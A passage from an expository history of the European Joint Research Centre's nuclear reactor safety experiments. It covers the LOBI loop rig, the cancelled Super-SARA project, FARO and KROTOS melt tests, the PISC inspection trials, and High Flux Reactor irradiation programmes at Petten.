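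The JRC operated the LOBI test rig at Ispra from 1979 to 1991, according to *The LOBI Integral System Test Facility Experimental Programme* (2012), a history of the project. Germany's research ministry financed the project at the start. The rig was modelled on a German-type power station with four cooling loops and an electrical output of 1,300 megawatts, but it had only two loops. One represented the loop with the broken pipe, and its steam generator had 8 tubes. The other represented the three intact loops, so its steam generator had 24.

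The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris that keeps a data bank of such experiments, lists LOBI's volume as 1/712 of the plant's and its maximum heating power as 5.3 megawatts. Power and volume shrank by the same factor, so multiplying by 712 gives the heat output of the full-size reactor:

$$5.3\ \text{MW} \times 712 \approx 3{,}770\ \text{MW}$$

A power station turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so this matches the 1,300 megawatts. LOBI had 64 heated rods, and 64 times 712 is about 45,600, close to the number of fuel rods in a German reactor of that size. Each litre of water in the rig received as much heat as in the plant, so events took the same time in both.

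The designers kept LOBI at the full height of the real system and reduced its volume only by making it narrower. Once the pumps stop, water circulates only because hot water is lighter than cold, and that driving force depends on the difference in height between the core and the steam generators. Reducing every dimension equally would have made LOBI about a ninth as tall as the real system and weakened this force. The gaps between the rods, through which all the cooling water had to pass, had a combined area of only 81 square centimetres. The designers made the main pipes wider than strict scaling required, because pipes less than 3 centimetres wide would have slowed the water far too much through friction. The narrower pipes in LOBI measured 4.6 centimetres.

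The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's data bank lists one of the large-break tests, A1-06, as *LOBI/A1-06, Loop for Blowdown Investigation, PWR Double-Ended 2A Cold-Leg Break* (1992). In a double-ended 2A break, the pipe breaks right through and water escapes from both ends, giving a total opening twice the pipe's cross-section. The cold leg is the pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor vessel. The rig's pumps were programmed to slow down gradually, as a plant's heavy pumps do after they lose power.

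To check an accident code against such a test, engineers model the rig's pipes, rods and wall thicknesses in the code and enter the conditions measured just before the break. They then run the code and compare its curves for pressure, flow and rod temperature with the recorded ones. If the code gets the pressure right but has the rods cooling thirty seconds too early, its formula for heat transfer is probably poor. Agreement with a small rig, however, does not prove the code right for a full-size plant.

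The codes belonged mostly to national organisations. In *The Future Activities of the Joint Research Centre* (1983), the European Commission named the French code CATHARE and the German code DRUFAN among the codes that LOBI should help to validate. It also wanted the tests to cover disturbances other than broken pipes, and the way operators interact with the plant. French and German engineers could test rival codes against the same measurements, from a rig that neither country's reactor industry controlled.

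*Consistent Post-Test Calculations for LOCA Scenarios in LOBI Integral Facility* describes how researchers used old measurements from LOBI to check a modern code, long after the JRC had shut the rig down. This work requires only the records and an accurate description of the pipework, so nobody has to keep the rig's 5.3 megawatts of heaters in working order.

### Super-SARA, the plan to damage real fuel inside ESSOR

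A nuclear fuel rod is a thin zirconium tube filled with ceramic pellets. When cooling fails, the tube softens, swells and may burst, and swollen rods narrow the channels that carry emergency cooling water. At higher temperatures the zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. An electric heater does not behave this way when it overheats, so an experimenter needs a bundle of real fuel in a working reactor to observe these effects together.

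Super-SARA would have put such a bundle inside ESSOR, in a separate water circuit called a loop. The operators would have deliberately cut off the cooling and recorded what happened to the rods. Pedini (1982) argued for the project before the European Parliament in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy and Research*. The plan was for 21 experiments on fuel very similar to that of commercial reactors, some of them reaching the conditions of a core melt. One aim was to reproduce the conditions of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979.

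The Super-SARA project had started in 1975, and the Council approved it one stage at a time. Many people doubted its value until the Three Mile Island accident made damaged fuel an urgent subject, and some still doubted it afterwards. In November 1979 Norman Lamont, a British minister, told parliament that other facilities for such research already existed or were under construction, and that he was not yet convinced Super-SARA was "fully cost-effective". Several other governments had raised concerns at the previous Council meeting, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of the British parliament.

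The Council nevertheless included Super-SARA in the programme for 1980 to 1983. The project's second phase was provisionally allocated 40.6 million units of account, with another review due before the end of 1980. The Italian government paid to build the loop. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute agreed to cooperate.

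By the autumn of 1982 the estimated cost had reached about 300 million ECU over ten years. Pedini blamed the JRC for making unrealistically low estimates in 1980 and confirming them in 1981. He also blamed the decision-making. Without a budget, the JRC could not sign the main contracts for the loop with Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. It had to use short-term contracts, which tempted Harwell to move its people to other work. The JRC had not received the money to build the loop or an order to stop, and some 160 staff at Ispra were waiting for clear instructions.

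The European Commission wanted to continue the project. Under the plan in its *Revision of the current JRC programme for 1983* (1982), the JRC would finish and test the equipment, obtain an operating licence from the Italian authorities and carry out the first tests in 1986. Those tests would only show that the experiment was feasible. The project would need about 30 million ECU a year until 1986, and at its peak the JRC would need 100 more posts than the Council had authorised.

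| What the Commission told the Council in November 1982 | Million ECU |
|---|---|
| Already invested in ESSOR, at current prices | about 300 |
| Already spent directly on Super-SARA | about 70 |
| Cost in 1983 of abandoning Super-SARA | about 7 |
| Cost of decommissioning ESSOR, over four years | about 23 |

The Community had already spent the money in the two large figures, so stopping was less expensive than it looked. Only the last two lines were future costs, and together they equalled one year's spending on Super-SARA. The Community would also have to decommission ESSOR eventually anyway.

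Pedini's better argument was that the Community was likely to build about twenty light-water reactors during the life of the project, for around 30,000 million ECU, and that Super-SARA could help make them safer for a tenth of that sum. The correct figure was one hundredth, which would have made his case stronger. He also thought that a nuclear safety programme at Ispra would be weak without ESSOR, and that the Council therefore had to choose between reviving the project and closing the reactor. The parliamentary committee backed the Commission's proposal unanimously, with four abstentions.

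The governments asked for another opinion, and in December 1982 three scientists examined the project: Birkhofer from Germany, Holm from Denmark and Teillac from France. They concluded that it would add only modestly to knowledge of reactor safety, bring low benefits for its cost and risk large overruns. This summary comes from a British minister's answer in Hansard (1983), and the British government was among the sceptics. But the Commission did not dispute the verdict in its next proposals, and it took up the scientists' advice to set up an international team to analyse results from other major experiments, including Phébus in France and NRU in Canada. Pedini had cited favourable technical opinions, but these mostly concerned the project's scientific merit. The three scientists also considered whether the Community needed its own test reactor for this purpose when it could get much of the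 information elsewhere.

Research ministers discussed the report on 8 February 1983 and asked for a JRC programme without Super-SARA. According to Hansard, John MacGregor, who had represented Britain at the meeting, told parliament that the ministers ended the project on 10 March. The framework programme that the Council approved that July, the first to bring the Community's research together in one plan, continued a shift away from energy. Guzzetti calculates that energy's share of Community research spending fell from 65.5 per cent in 1982 to 50 per cent in 1985, while the share for industrial competitiveness rose from 17 to 32 per cent. The request for more money and staff for Super-SARA came when governments were turning to other subjects.

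The way the Community funded Super-SARA also made the project fragile. Britain could not simply leave, because the project belonged to the JRC's common programme and all its money came from Community funds, as another minister explained in Hansard a week before the February meeting. Member states that doubted the project therefore had to help pay for it, and they also had a vote on it. Under a supplementary programme like the one for the HFR, they could have stayed out and left its supporters to pay.

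The Commission moved the 90 people on the project team to other safety research. Forty went to reactor safety, ten to the fuel cycle and forty to non-nuclear hazards such as chemical plants. ESSOR shut down in 1983. The Commission at first proposed a reversible shutdown, with the fuel and heavy water removed and the core sealed. It wanted to release the operators sooner and keep open the possibility of other nuclear experiments in the complex.

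### FARO and KROTOS: molten core material and water

If cooling fails for long enough, the core melts. Molten fuel may then fall into water, either in the bottom of the reactor vessel or on the floor beneath it, and under some conditions this causes a steam explosion. The melt first breaks into large drops, each surrounded by a film of steam that slows the transfer of heat. Some disturbance then collapses the film. Water touches the melt, the drops shatter into fine fragments with a much larger combined surface, and the water around them turns to steam almost at once. The resulting pressure wave collapses the film around neighbouring drops, spreading the explosion through the mixture. A strong enough explosion could damage the vessel or the containment building.

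The JRC's 1980 programme already included a project on such interactions between fuel and coolant, with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a partner. FARO, however, began with fast reactors, which are cooled with liquid metal. In March 1983 the European Commission planned to use it to study how a molten core in such a reactor would get rid of the heat it continues to produce. The melt would come from a furnace, while parallel experiments in reactors at Grenoble and Mol would use nuclear heating. Interest in fast reactors then faded, and Ispra turned FARO towards water-cooled ones. By 1995 Ispra's reactor safety work concentrated on severe accidents in present and future light-water reactors, according to CORDIS's *JRC Institute for Safety Technology*.

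The crew at FARO melted uranium dioxide and zirconium dioxide, the main ingredients of a molten core, and poured well over 100 kilograms into water in the biggest tests. KROTOS, a smaller rig, used a few kilograms at a time in a narrow tube where instruments could follow the pressure wave. Its crew could also trigger an explosion by setting off a small charge of gas at the bottom of the tube.

Many laboratories avoided real core material because it melts at well over 2,500°C and contains uranium. They commonly substituted alumina (aluminium oxide), which melts at about 2,050°C. At KROTOS, the crew tested both alumina and a mixture of uranium and zirconium oxides. In cold water, alumina exploded violently, often without a trigger. The mixture did not explode on its own, and when the crew triggered it, the explosions were much weaker. FARO's large pours did not explode spontaneously either.

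One likely explanation is that core melt breaks into smaller drops than alumina does. Small drops produce more steam, which pushes the water away, and they freeze sooner on the outside, leaving less liquid to shatter. The result was reassuring, but it covered a limited range of melt compositions, water depths and pressures. It also suggested that calculations based on alumina were too pessimistic for a real reactor, which was a large correction for assessments of containment buildings. Obtaining this result required a laboratory with permission to melt kilograms of uranium.

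### PISC: a test of the inspectors

A reactor pressure vessel is a welded steel cylinder with walls about 20 centimetres thick, lined with a layer of stainless steel called cladding. It has no backup if it breaks. Operators therefore inspect it periodically for cracks, and engineers calculate whether each crack they find could grow large enough to be dangerous. The calculation is of little use if the inspectors miss a crack or report it as half its real size. In the 1970s the industry had inspection rules, certified staff and many inspection reports, but few measurements of how often inspectors found cracks and sized them correctly.

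The usual method is ultrasonic testing. An inspector moves a probe over the steel, sending in short pulses of sound. A crack reflects some of the sound, and the delay of the echo gives the crack's distance from the probe. The strength of the echo depends on the crack's size, but also on its angle and surface, because a smooth crack acts like a mirror and may reflect the sound away from the probe. Inspectors therefore use probes that send sound in at several angles.

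Ultrasonic inspectors need a rule for which echoes to ignore, since welds and cladding produce many weak ones. They take a steel block with drilled holes of known size and record how the echo from a hole weakens with depth. They use the resulting curve, called the distance-amplitude correction (DAC), as the reference. Under a procedure with a threshold of 50 per cent DAC, they record only echoes at least half as strong as the reference.

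The inspection rules came largely from Section XI of the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which many European countries also followed. The first trial by PISC (originally the Plate Inspection Steering Committee) tested the 1974 version on thick welded plates with deliberately introduced flaws. Crutzen, who worked on the trials at Ispra, called its performance "somewhat poor" in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*. Some teams had done better with alternative procedures. But the plates had few flaws of intermediate size, and some flaws overlapped and could not be separated in the analysis, so defenders of the code could reasonably ask for a better trial.

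#### How the second trial worked

PISC II was a joint programme of the Commission and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Representatives of fifteen countries sat on its managing group, under a chairman from the British atomic energy authority. Ispra's staff organised the trial as operating agent, and its inspection laboratory served as referee. The Commission paid for this work from the JRC's direct-action budget. The countries contributed test pieces, inspection teams and expertise instead of money.

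This division of costs probably avoided much of the trouble that ORGEL had faced. Each government that sent a team spent its money at home, paying its own inspectors to find out how well they performed, so governments did not have to argue about which country should get the contracts.

The protocol was that of a round robin, in which the same objects pass from one participant to the next:

1. The organisers prepared four heavy steel assemblies with a total of 120 flaws, most of them imitations of flaws that develop while a reactor is in service. One was a realistic copy of the place where a main pipe joins the vessel of a pressurised-water reactor, and another copied the same part of a boiling-water reactor.
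2. The assemblies travelled for two and a half years. Fifty teams examined them without knowing where the flaws were, and reported the position and size of everything they found.
3. All four were back at Ispra by September 1984. The organisers then cut them up to establish where each flaw really was, how large it was and what it looked like.
4. Analysts compared each team's report with the pieces of steel.

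Cutting up the assemblies was expensive and irreversible, but it made the trial's results authoritative. Without it, analysts could only have compared ultrasonic readings with each other or assumed the flaws were as the manufacturer had intended. Some of the flaws had changed considerably during implantation, and one plate had many small unintended flaws next to the intended ones.

The analysts counted more than whether a team had found a flaw. Under the ASME rules, flaws above a certain size are unacceptable, and the operator has to deal with them. So an inspector can fail in two ways, by missing a serious flaw altogether or by finding it and reporting it as small enough to leave alone. If *D* is the share of unacceptable flaws that a team detects, and *S* is the share of those that it also sizes well enough to reject, the rate of correct rejection is

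$$R = D \times S \le D$$

An inspection team that finds 80 out of 100 dangerous cracks and sizes three quarters of those correctly will reject only 60. Better sizing could raise this to 80 at most. The trial also counted the harmless flaws that teams rejected, because unnecessary repairs to a reactor vessel are expensive and may weaken it.

#### What separated good inspections from bad ones

The results depended strongly on the procedure. Teams that followed the usual industrial practice, with a threshold of 50 per cent, performed worst.

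| Procedure | Finding flaws | Judging unacceptable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| ASME type, 50 per cent threshold | Lowest detection rate | Lowest rate of correct rejection |
| ASME type, 20 per cent threshold | Clearly better | Better, but never perfect, because some flaws remained undetected |
| ASME type, 35 per cent threshold, with 70-degree and tandem probes added | As good as a 10 per cent threshold, on one plate | Not compared separately |
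| Only 45-degree and 70-degree probes, 20 per cent threshold | Close to the full set of probes | Close to the full set, with fewer harmless flaws rejected |
| Special procedures with advanced sizing | Nearly perfect | Perfect after adding 3 to 6 millimetres to each reported size |

The simplest improvement was to lower the threshold for recording echoes. But if a manufacturer had approved a vessel at 50 per cent, an inspector using 20 per cent years later would find many previously unrecorded echoes, and the operator would have to explain all of them. Crutzen therefore suggested using the lower threshold where it mattered most, in the first 25 millimetres below the cladding. He also wanted manufacturers to check new vessels at 10 per cent, so that later inspections at 20 per cent could be compared with a full earlier record.

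The 70-degree probe made a large difference close to the inner surface, where a crack is most dangerous. It works well with the 45-degree probe because each detects flaws that the other tends to miss. Adding further probes raised performance by only a few per cent and caused more needless rejections. The fourth row of the table is partly calculated, because the analysts constructed some procedures on paper by combining the recorded signals of individual probes.

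The special procedures often used time-of-flight diffraction (TOFD), which calculates a crack's height from the difference in arrival times of the faint waves that spread from its two tips. Because TOFD depends on timing rather than echo strength, cracks that reflect poorly are less likely to cause errors. Most of the special procedures needed slow mechanical scanners, several weeks of data processing and a highly qualified team to interpret the results. But one team that did routine inspections up to 20 times a year scanned the whole nozzle assembly in less than an hour and produced good results quickly. The slowness was apparently due to inexperience with new equipment rather than to the method.

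The inspectors' work affected the results as much as their equipment did. Teams performed better when they spent more time collecting data and when better-qualified people evaluated it. Some advanced techniques worked well mainly when their developers used them. Crutzen also reports that some teams, used to artificial flaws of simple shape, often dismissed cracks that their instruments had detected.

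#### The wrong kind of practice flaw

The most important finding concerned the flaws, which the analysts sorted into three categories. Category A contained smooth cracks with sharp edges, like those caused by metal fatigue. Category B contained rough cracks, including some that had changed during implantation. Category C contained flaws with volume, such as pores and slag trapped in a weld.

Smooth, sharp cracks were the hardest to detect, and they are also the most likely to make a vessel fail. Inspectors set up their equipment on calibration blocks with rounded flaws, which were easier to detect. A team could pass every check on such a block and still be unable to find fatigue cracks reliably. Crutzen concluded that the blocks were good enough for adjusting equipment but not for verifying a procedure. He thought simple blocks with artificial category A flaws were sufficient for verification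 in many cases, so elaborate copies with real cracks were not always needed.

Throughout the trials, teams were worse at sizing flaws than at detecting them. They tended to overestimate the size of flaws deep in the wall, which is a safe mistake, but more often underestimated flaws near the cladding. The worst case was a smooth, sharp crack at least 25 millimetres high, just under the cladding, because teams were likely to undersize it and it was about the size at which a crack becomes critical. Even advanced sizing techniques failed on some flaws, though they gave perfect results for others. The teams also measured length less accurately than height.

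Crutzen lists several limits of PISC II. Many teams scanned by hand, although operators normally inspect real vessels with automatic equipment. Most of the flaws were artificial, although those in category A gave ultrasonic echoes similar to those of real fatigue cracks. The teams worked in laboratories, where radiation did not force them to wear protective clothing or hurry. These conditions probably made their results better than they would have been at a reactor. The effect of the other limits is harder to judge, since people scanning by hand, unlike automatic equipment, can get tired but can also notice something odd.

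#### From results to inspection rules

One of PISC II's three stated objectives was to bring its conclusions to regulators and the bodies that write inspection codes. The conclusions were easy to turn into rules: inspectors should record weaker echoes, add a 70-degree probe for the area near the surface, and verify each procedure on flaws that resemble real cracks. When Crutzen presented the results, a new proposal for a 10 or 20 per cent threshold in the ASME code was already under discussion.

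The last recommendation departed furthest from existing rules, which prescribed how to inspect and treated any inspection that followed them as adequate. PISC had shown that inspectors could follow the rules and still miss serious cracks. In 1989 ASME added an appendix to Section XI that requires inspectors, their equipment and their procedure to pass a practical test together, on specimens whose flaws are not disclosed to the inspectors. The US regulator later made such tests compulsory. European operators and the JRC set up their own network for qualifying inspections. It is difficult to say how much of this was due to PISC, because Britain and the United States were running trials at the same time and getting similar results. But PISC was the largest of these trials, and fifteen countries had helped design it, so it was hard for any national industry to dismiss the findings as relevant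 only to other countries.

A third phase, PISC III, addressed gaps in the second by using real flaws and larger components and by comparing manual and mechanised scanning. It also extended the trials to stainless steel pipes, whose coarse grain scatters sound and makes cracks much harder to detect, especially where one side of the weld is cast steel. More than 25 teams from 10 countries took part in the stainless steel studies.

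The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had its contractor, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, analyse three major round robins from between 1981 and 1990 together, including PISC's stainless steel tests. It wanted comparable figures for flaw detection and sizing, and to see what new technology had changed. The results could be combined because each trial had recorded the true flaws as well as the inspectors' reports.

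### Why the large rigs closed

LOBI stopped in 1991, and the melt experiments in FARO and KROTOS ended in 1999. Lack of money was probably the main reason, along with shrinking demand for the results.

In 1983 the Commission admitted that Ispra's infrastructure was expensive because the site had been designed for far more ambitious programmes than it now had, and that the general services had deteriorated. It hoped to spread the costs by attracting large international machines, including a fusion experiment and the planned European synchrotron, a powerful X-ray source. Ispra got neither machine, and the synchrotron went to Grenoble.

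Then the JRC had to find customers. The Commission asked a panel of senior industrialists to advise on the centre's future, and during 1987 the JRC began to change its programmes to appeal to potential new clients, according to the JRC's *JRC 1987*. By 1995 commercial work brought in more than 20 per cent of the budget of Ispra's safety institute, the highest share until then. A large accident rig is hard to finance this way because it needs a permanent crew even when no one has ordered a test, and because its results are most useful to regulators, who have little money for experiments, and to manufacturers, who were selling few reactors. Reactor orders in western Europe almost stopped after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Italy, the host country, voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987 and closed its last power reactors by 1990.

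LOBI had also served most of its purpose. After twelve years of tests, code developers had a large set of data and would have learned less from another pipe-break test than from the first ones. The melt experiments were less complete and left open questions about why core material and alumina behave so differently. KROTOS went to the French CEA, which rebuilt it at its Cadarache centre and continued the tests.

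In 1996 the safety institute merged with the JRC's institute for systems engineering and informatics. By then, the Ispra staff who had worked on reactor accidents were also assessing chemical plants, modelling wetlands and testing how large structures withstand earthquakes.

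## What the High Flux Reactor at Petten tests, from 1961 to today

The HFR has outlasted all the large rigs at Ispra. It first sustained a chain reaction on 9 November 1961, reached its present power of 45 megawatts by 1970, and now runs for about 250 days a year. Its neutrons age samples of steel, graphite and nuclear fuel for people who design, run or study reactors. They also make radioactive isotopes for hospitals, which has become the reactor's main use.

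### The core, the pool and the hot cells

The core sits in a closed aluminium vessel inside an open pool, an arrangement called tank-in-pool. Ordinary water pumped through the vessel cools the fuel and slows the neutrons. The pool water shields the staff, who handle equipment from above with long tools.

De Haas's *The High Flux Reactor (HFR)* (2013) maps the core as a nine-by-nine grid. Fuel fills 33 of the places, control rods fill six, and 17 are free for experiments. Nine of these 17 have fuel on all four sides, and the other eight lie against the reflector, whose beryllium blocks cover three sides of the core. The fourth side faces the poolside facility, where a mechanism can move a rig towards or away from the core while the reactor is running. In a ramp test, experimenters use this to raise the power of a fuel rod quickly and find out whether its casing cracks. Nuclear Engineering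 International's *How will the High Flux Reactor enter the third millennium?* (1999) counted 12 neutron beams, used for basic research and cancer treatment.

The neutrons also age the reactor itself, hardening the aluminium alloy of its vessel and making it less tough. The operators replaced the original vessel in 1984. *Surveillance Program Results for the High Flux Reactor Vessel Material* (2014) describes the programme they use to monitor the alloy's ageing. The reactor used to run on highly enriched uranium, which is also suitable for weapons. Under pressure from the United States, the operators switched to low-enriched fuel, in which less than 20 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, and completed the change in May 2006.

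The hot cells are on the same campus, so technicians can open a radioactive capsule without first sending it across Europe.

### LYRA-10, from the question to the results

Operators can hardly replace a reactor pressure vessel, so its steel limits the life of a power station. Neutrons make the steel brittle, which is most dangerous if cold emergency water hits a hot vessel under pressure, because the sudden contraction could make a crack grow. Researchers have long known that copper speeds up the embrittlement. They knew less about nickel, manganese and silicon, whose combined effect may become serious only after decades. The JRC and NRG designed the LYRA-10 experiment to study this effect.

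The LYRA-10 experiment needed steels that differed in as few ways as possible. *TEM characterization of microstructure and radiation-induced defects in western PWR model steels* (Pereira, Naziris and colleagues, 2024) gives the composition of four of them. Three are almost identical except for their nickel content (0.58, 0.96 and 1.90 per cent), and the fourth has high nickel and more manganese. Other samples imitated the vessel steels and welds of Russian-designed VVER-1000 reactors. *The LYRA-10 Experiment* (D'Agata, Acosta Iborra and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 600 specimens in all.

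The specimens went into a reloadable capsule at the poolside, behind a shield that reduced heating of the steel by gamma rays. Temperature affects the results because heat reverses some of the damage to the steel as it occurs, so a heater with a controller kept the specimens close to 290°C, about the temperature of a working vessel. The average over the whole campaign was 286°C.

The HFR runs in cycles of about four weeks, with a few days between them for changing fuel and experiments. LYRA-10 began in May 2007 and took until 2018 to complete the 16 cycles it needed, or about 467 days at full power. *Operation and Utilisation of the High Flux Reactor* (Fütterer, D’Agata and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rig had completed only eight cycles by the end of 2014. It was idle while staff repaired the temperature controller and other parts and updated the safety documents. The original plan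 was to stop after 13 cycles, but the campaign went on to almost twice the planned fluence.

Technicians then recovered the specimens in the hot cells, and NRG shipped material to six laboratories in Slovakia, Hungary, Finland, the Czech Republic, Germany and Ukraine. Researchers there pulled some specimens apart, broke others with a swinging hammer and examined the fragments under electron microscopes. They had done more than 1,300 tests by August 2023, according to CORDIS's *STRUctural MATerials research for safe Long Term Operation of LWR NPPs*.

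The steels hardened, as expected. Among four VVER-1000 welds, the one with the most nickel and manganese combined hardened most. Heating irradiated steel to 450°C for 40 hours restored much of its original behaviour, so operators might be able to treat an old vessel this way. Pereira and colleagues could not find the tiny defects they expected, perhaps because their microscope was not sharp enough. They also found extra molybdenum-rich particles that they could not explain.

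The partners published their results and put most of the data into a JRC database. *Master curve reference temperature behavior of steels* (2025) suggests using the toughness measurements to develop better formulas for assessing the lifetime of power stations. Such formulas would be useful to regulators, but LYRA-10 is not known to have been used in a licensing decision so far.

### How many days at Petten equal forty years in a power station

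LYRA-10 reached a fluence of 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> neutrons per square centimetre. This counts only fast neutrons, with energies above one million electronvolts, which do most of the damage to steel. Dividing by the time in seconds gives the average flux:

$$\varphi_{\text{HFR}} = \frac{1.1 \times 10^{20}}{467 \times 86{,}400} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{12}\ \text{neutrons per cm}^2\ \text{per second}$$

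The flux inside the core is much higher, but LYRA stood outside it. In a pressurised-water reactor, the inner wall of the vessel receives around 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup> fast neutrons per square centimetre per second, according to Ortner, Styman and Long (2024), in *The effects of flux on the radiation-induced embrittlement of reactor pressure vessel steels*. For the same fluence in both places, the time needed at Petten is

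$$t_{\text{HFR}} = t_{\text{wall}} \times \frac{\varphi_{\text{wall}}}{\varphi_{\text{HFR}}}$$

Forty years at full power are 14,610 days. With a wall flux of 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>, the HFR needs about 270 days, or roughly nine cycles. The answer depends heavily on the power station:

| Flux at the vessel wall (neutrons per cm² per second) | HFR days equal to 40 full-power years | Full-power years equal to all of LYRA-10 |
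|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 54 | 350 |
| 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 270 | 70 |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 540 | 35 |

CORDIS's *Researching materials for safe long-term operation of nuclear plant pressurised water reactors* compares the LYRA-10 fluence to more than 60 years of operation. The comparison is correct for a vessel with mid-range flux but too optimistic for one with the highest flux.

### Whether fast ageing is the same as slow ageing

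The calculation assumes that only the total number of neutrons matters, but there is a good physical reason to think the rate at which they arrive matters too. A fast neutron knocks atoms out of their places in the metal, leaving gaps. The gaps and displaced atoms move through the steel, and some carry nickel, manganese or copper with them. These elements gather in clusters, which make the steel harder and more brittle. Under intense irradiation there are many more gaps and displaced atoms at any moment, so the atoms fill the gaps sooner, and the other elements are carried less far for each neutron received. A test reactor may therefore understate how brittle the steel will become over decades in a power station. It can also overstate this, because a very high flux may produce additional short-lived defects that harden the steel.

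A group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested this by irradiating the same steels at three different rates. Of twelve steels with little copper, eight hardened less at higher flux for the same fluence, and the other four showed hardly any difference. The group proposed a correction. For a fast and a slow irradiation with the same effect on the steel, it amounts to

$$\Phi_{\text{slow}} = \Phi_{\text{fast}} \times \left(\frac{\varphi_{\text{slow}}}{\varphi_{\text{fast}}}\right)^{p}$$

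If *p* is zero, the rate makes no difference. The group's data at high fluences fit a value of 0.25. Other analyses suggest that the effect disappears below a flux of about 10<sup>11</sup>. Applying the correction from LYRA-10's flux down to that level leaves 44 per cent of the fluence and reduces the 70 years in the middle row of the table to about 30. This is a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on the value of *p*, which researchers have not settled.

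Some evidence contradicts the correction. A Japanese team compared two steels over a similar range of fluxes and found no trend. Ortner and colleagues could not attribute all such contradictions to poor data. They also checked whether embrittlement speeds up after a certain fluence, as some researchers fear, and found the comparable data evenly split.

Researchers try to connect the fast tests with real vessels through surveillance specimens. These are pieces of vessel steel that an operator places inside the power reactor, slightly closer to the core than the vessel wall, where they age up to five times faster than the wall. They are a much better guide to the next few years than test reactor results. But an operator who wants to run a station for 80 years needs data from beyond its present age, and a test reactor can supply them sooner because it ages steel faster.

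### Graphite for Britain's gas-cooled reactors

The clearest case of a regulator using HFR data comes from Britain, which has since left Euratom. EDF, the French-owned company that runs Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, had to show how their graphite cores would age. Each core is a stack of graphite bricks with channels for the fuel and control rods, and nobody can replace the bricks. Neutrons first make the graphite shrink and later make it swell, while the carbon dioxide coolant slowly corrodes and weakens it. At some point the inside of a brick is swelling while the outside is still shrinking, and the brick may crack. If enough bricks crack and shift, an earthquake might distort the channels and prevent the control rods from going in.

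EDF commissioned NRG to age the graphite ahead of the reactors, in a programme called BLACKSTONE. EDF staff cut small samples out of working cores, and NRG irradiated them further at Petten. A gas mixture containing carbon dioxide flowed through the rig, so the samples lost weight as they would in a power station. The target temperature was 420°C, and the graphite aged about five to ten times as fast as in a power station, according to NRG (2020). In the hot cells, staff measured the samples' size, strength and stiffness, and how much they expanded when heated.

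The first phase ended in 2012. After the British regulator had evaluated the data and methods, EDF used the data in an updated safety case, the document in which a licence holder argues that its reactor is safe. The regulator's own account, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Assessment of EDF’s graphite materials properties model in NP/SC 7766 V10 SS1* (2020), is more informative because it includes criticism. In it, an inspector examined the case for restarting Reactor 3 at Hunterston B in Scotland. The reactor had been shut down since early 2018, when an inspection found more cracks than expected. EDF's model of the graphite combined the BLACKSTONE data with older experiments and measurements from its reactors.

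The inspector accepted the model for the limited period that EDF had asked for, but had several objections to the Petten samples:

- In the power station, the surrounding brick had squeezed and stretched the graphite, whereas at Petten the samples were free to change shape.
- Nobody knew exactly how much a sample had shrunk before EDF removed it. EDF could therefore use only the rate of change at Petten, not the total.
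- The data suggested that weight loss slightly delays the point at which shrinking turns to swelling. An unnoticed error in the temperature at Petten could have produced the same result.

The regulator had also asked specialists at the University of Manchester and a government laboratory to build a rival model, largely from the same data. Their predictions of brick stresses were similar to EDF's, but they predicted different changes in brick size. The inspector concluded that there was no unique way to predict the size changes beyond the age the reactor had already reached. Comparing models can reveal a doubtful formula but not an error in measurements they share. The inspector therefore asked for calculations that varied the uncertain quantities, and recommended recalibrating the model with the latest inspection results. The regulator permitted the restart in August 2020.

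NRG, which operates the High Flux Reactor, credits BLACKSTONE and a related test of graphite under load with more than 40 extra reactor-years across the British fleet, or almost three years for each of 14 reactors. This claim comes from NRG's advertising for its services. The extensions also depended on inspections and on studies of how much cracking a core can tolerate, so BLACKSTONE was at most a necessary part of the evidence.

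The third phase, completed in 2022, studied graphite from the newer stations at Heysham 2 and Torness. The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepted a new safety case for both stations in its *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024). It redacted the passages on material properties, so the published version does not show whether the third-phase data were used.

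### Fuel for a Chinese reactor, and two tests that failed

Tsinghua University in Beijing made the fuel for the HTR-PM, a high-temperature reactor in China's Shandong province, and had to qualify it to support the reactor's licensing. The fuel comes in graphite balls, called pebbles, each with about 12,000 coated uranium particles inside. The coatings are supposed to hold in the radioactive products of fission even in a severe accident.

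NRG irradiated five fuel pebbles from September 2012 to 30 December 2014. It enclosed them in graphite shells fitted with temperature sensors and kept their centres at a constant temperature. For the main measurement, equipment built by the JRC passed gas over the pebbles to carry any escaping fission gas to a detector, so a broken coating would have shown up while the reactor was still running. According to NRG PALLAS, none of the 60,000 coated particles in the pebbles failed.

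The irradiation tested the fuel under normal operation. Fütterer and colleagues describe a planned second step for accident conditions, in which the JRC would heat each pebble in a special furnace at Karlsruhe and measure what escaped. The irradiation was clearly meant for the licensing of the HTR-PM, as World Nuclear News' *Irradiation trials of HTR-PM fuel completed* also reported, but it is unclear how much weight the Chinese regulator gave to the result. The reactor entered commercial operation in December 2023.

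Two more recent fuel tests at Petten produced much less. They were meant to measure creep, the slow deformation of fuel under load, in uranium oxide and in a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides. The JRC made the fuel discs. The two rigs were identical so that researchers could compare the materials directly. Irradiation began at the end of June 2020. The uranium rig leaked in its first cycle, and the mixed-oxide rig leaked in May 2021, after four more cycles. An outside team found no definite cause but suspected the brazing alloy and the way the manufacturer had ground the thin tubes, according to the European Commission's *Operation of the High Flux Reactor in the period 2020-23* (2025).

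### How medical isotopes came to dominate

The most important isotope from Petten is molybdenum-99. It decays into technetium-99m, which doctors inject to obtain images of the heart, bones and other organs. Technetium-99m is used in about 80 per cent of nuclear diagnostic procedures. To make molybdenum-99, the operators irradiate small uranium targets for several days, and chemists then extract it from the fission products. Half of it decays within 66 hours and about a sixth is left after a week, so hospitals can't stockpile it and reactors have to produce it all year round.

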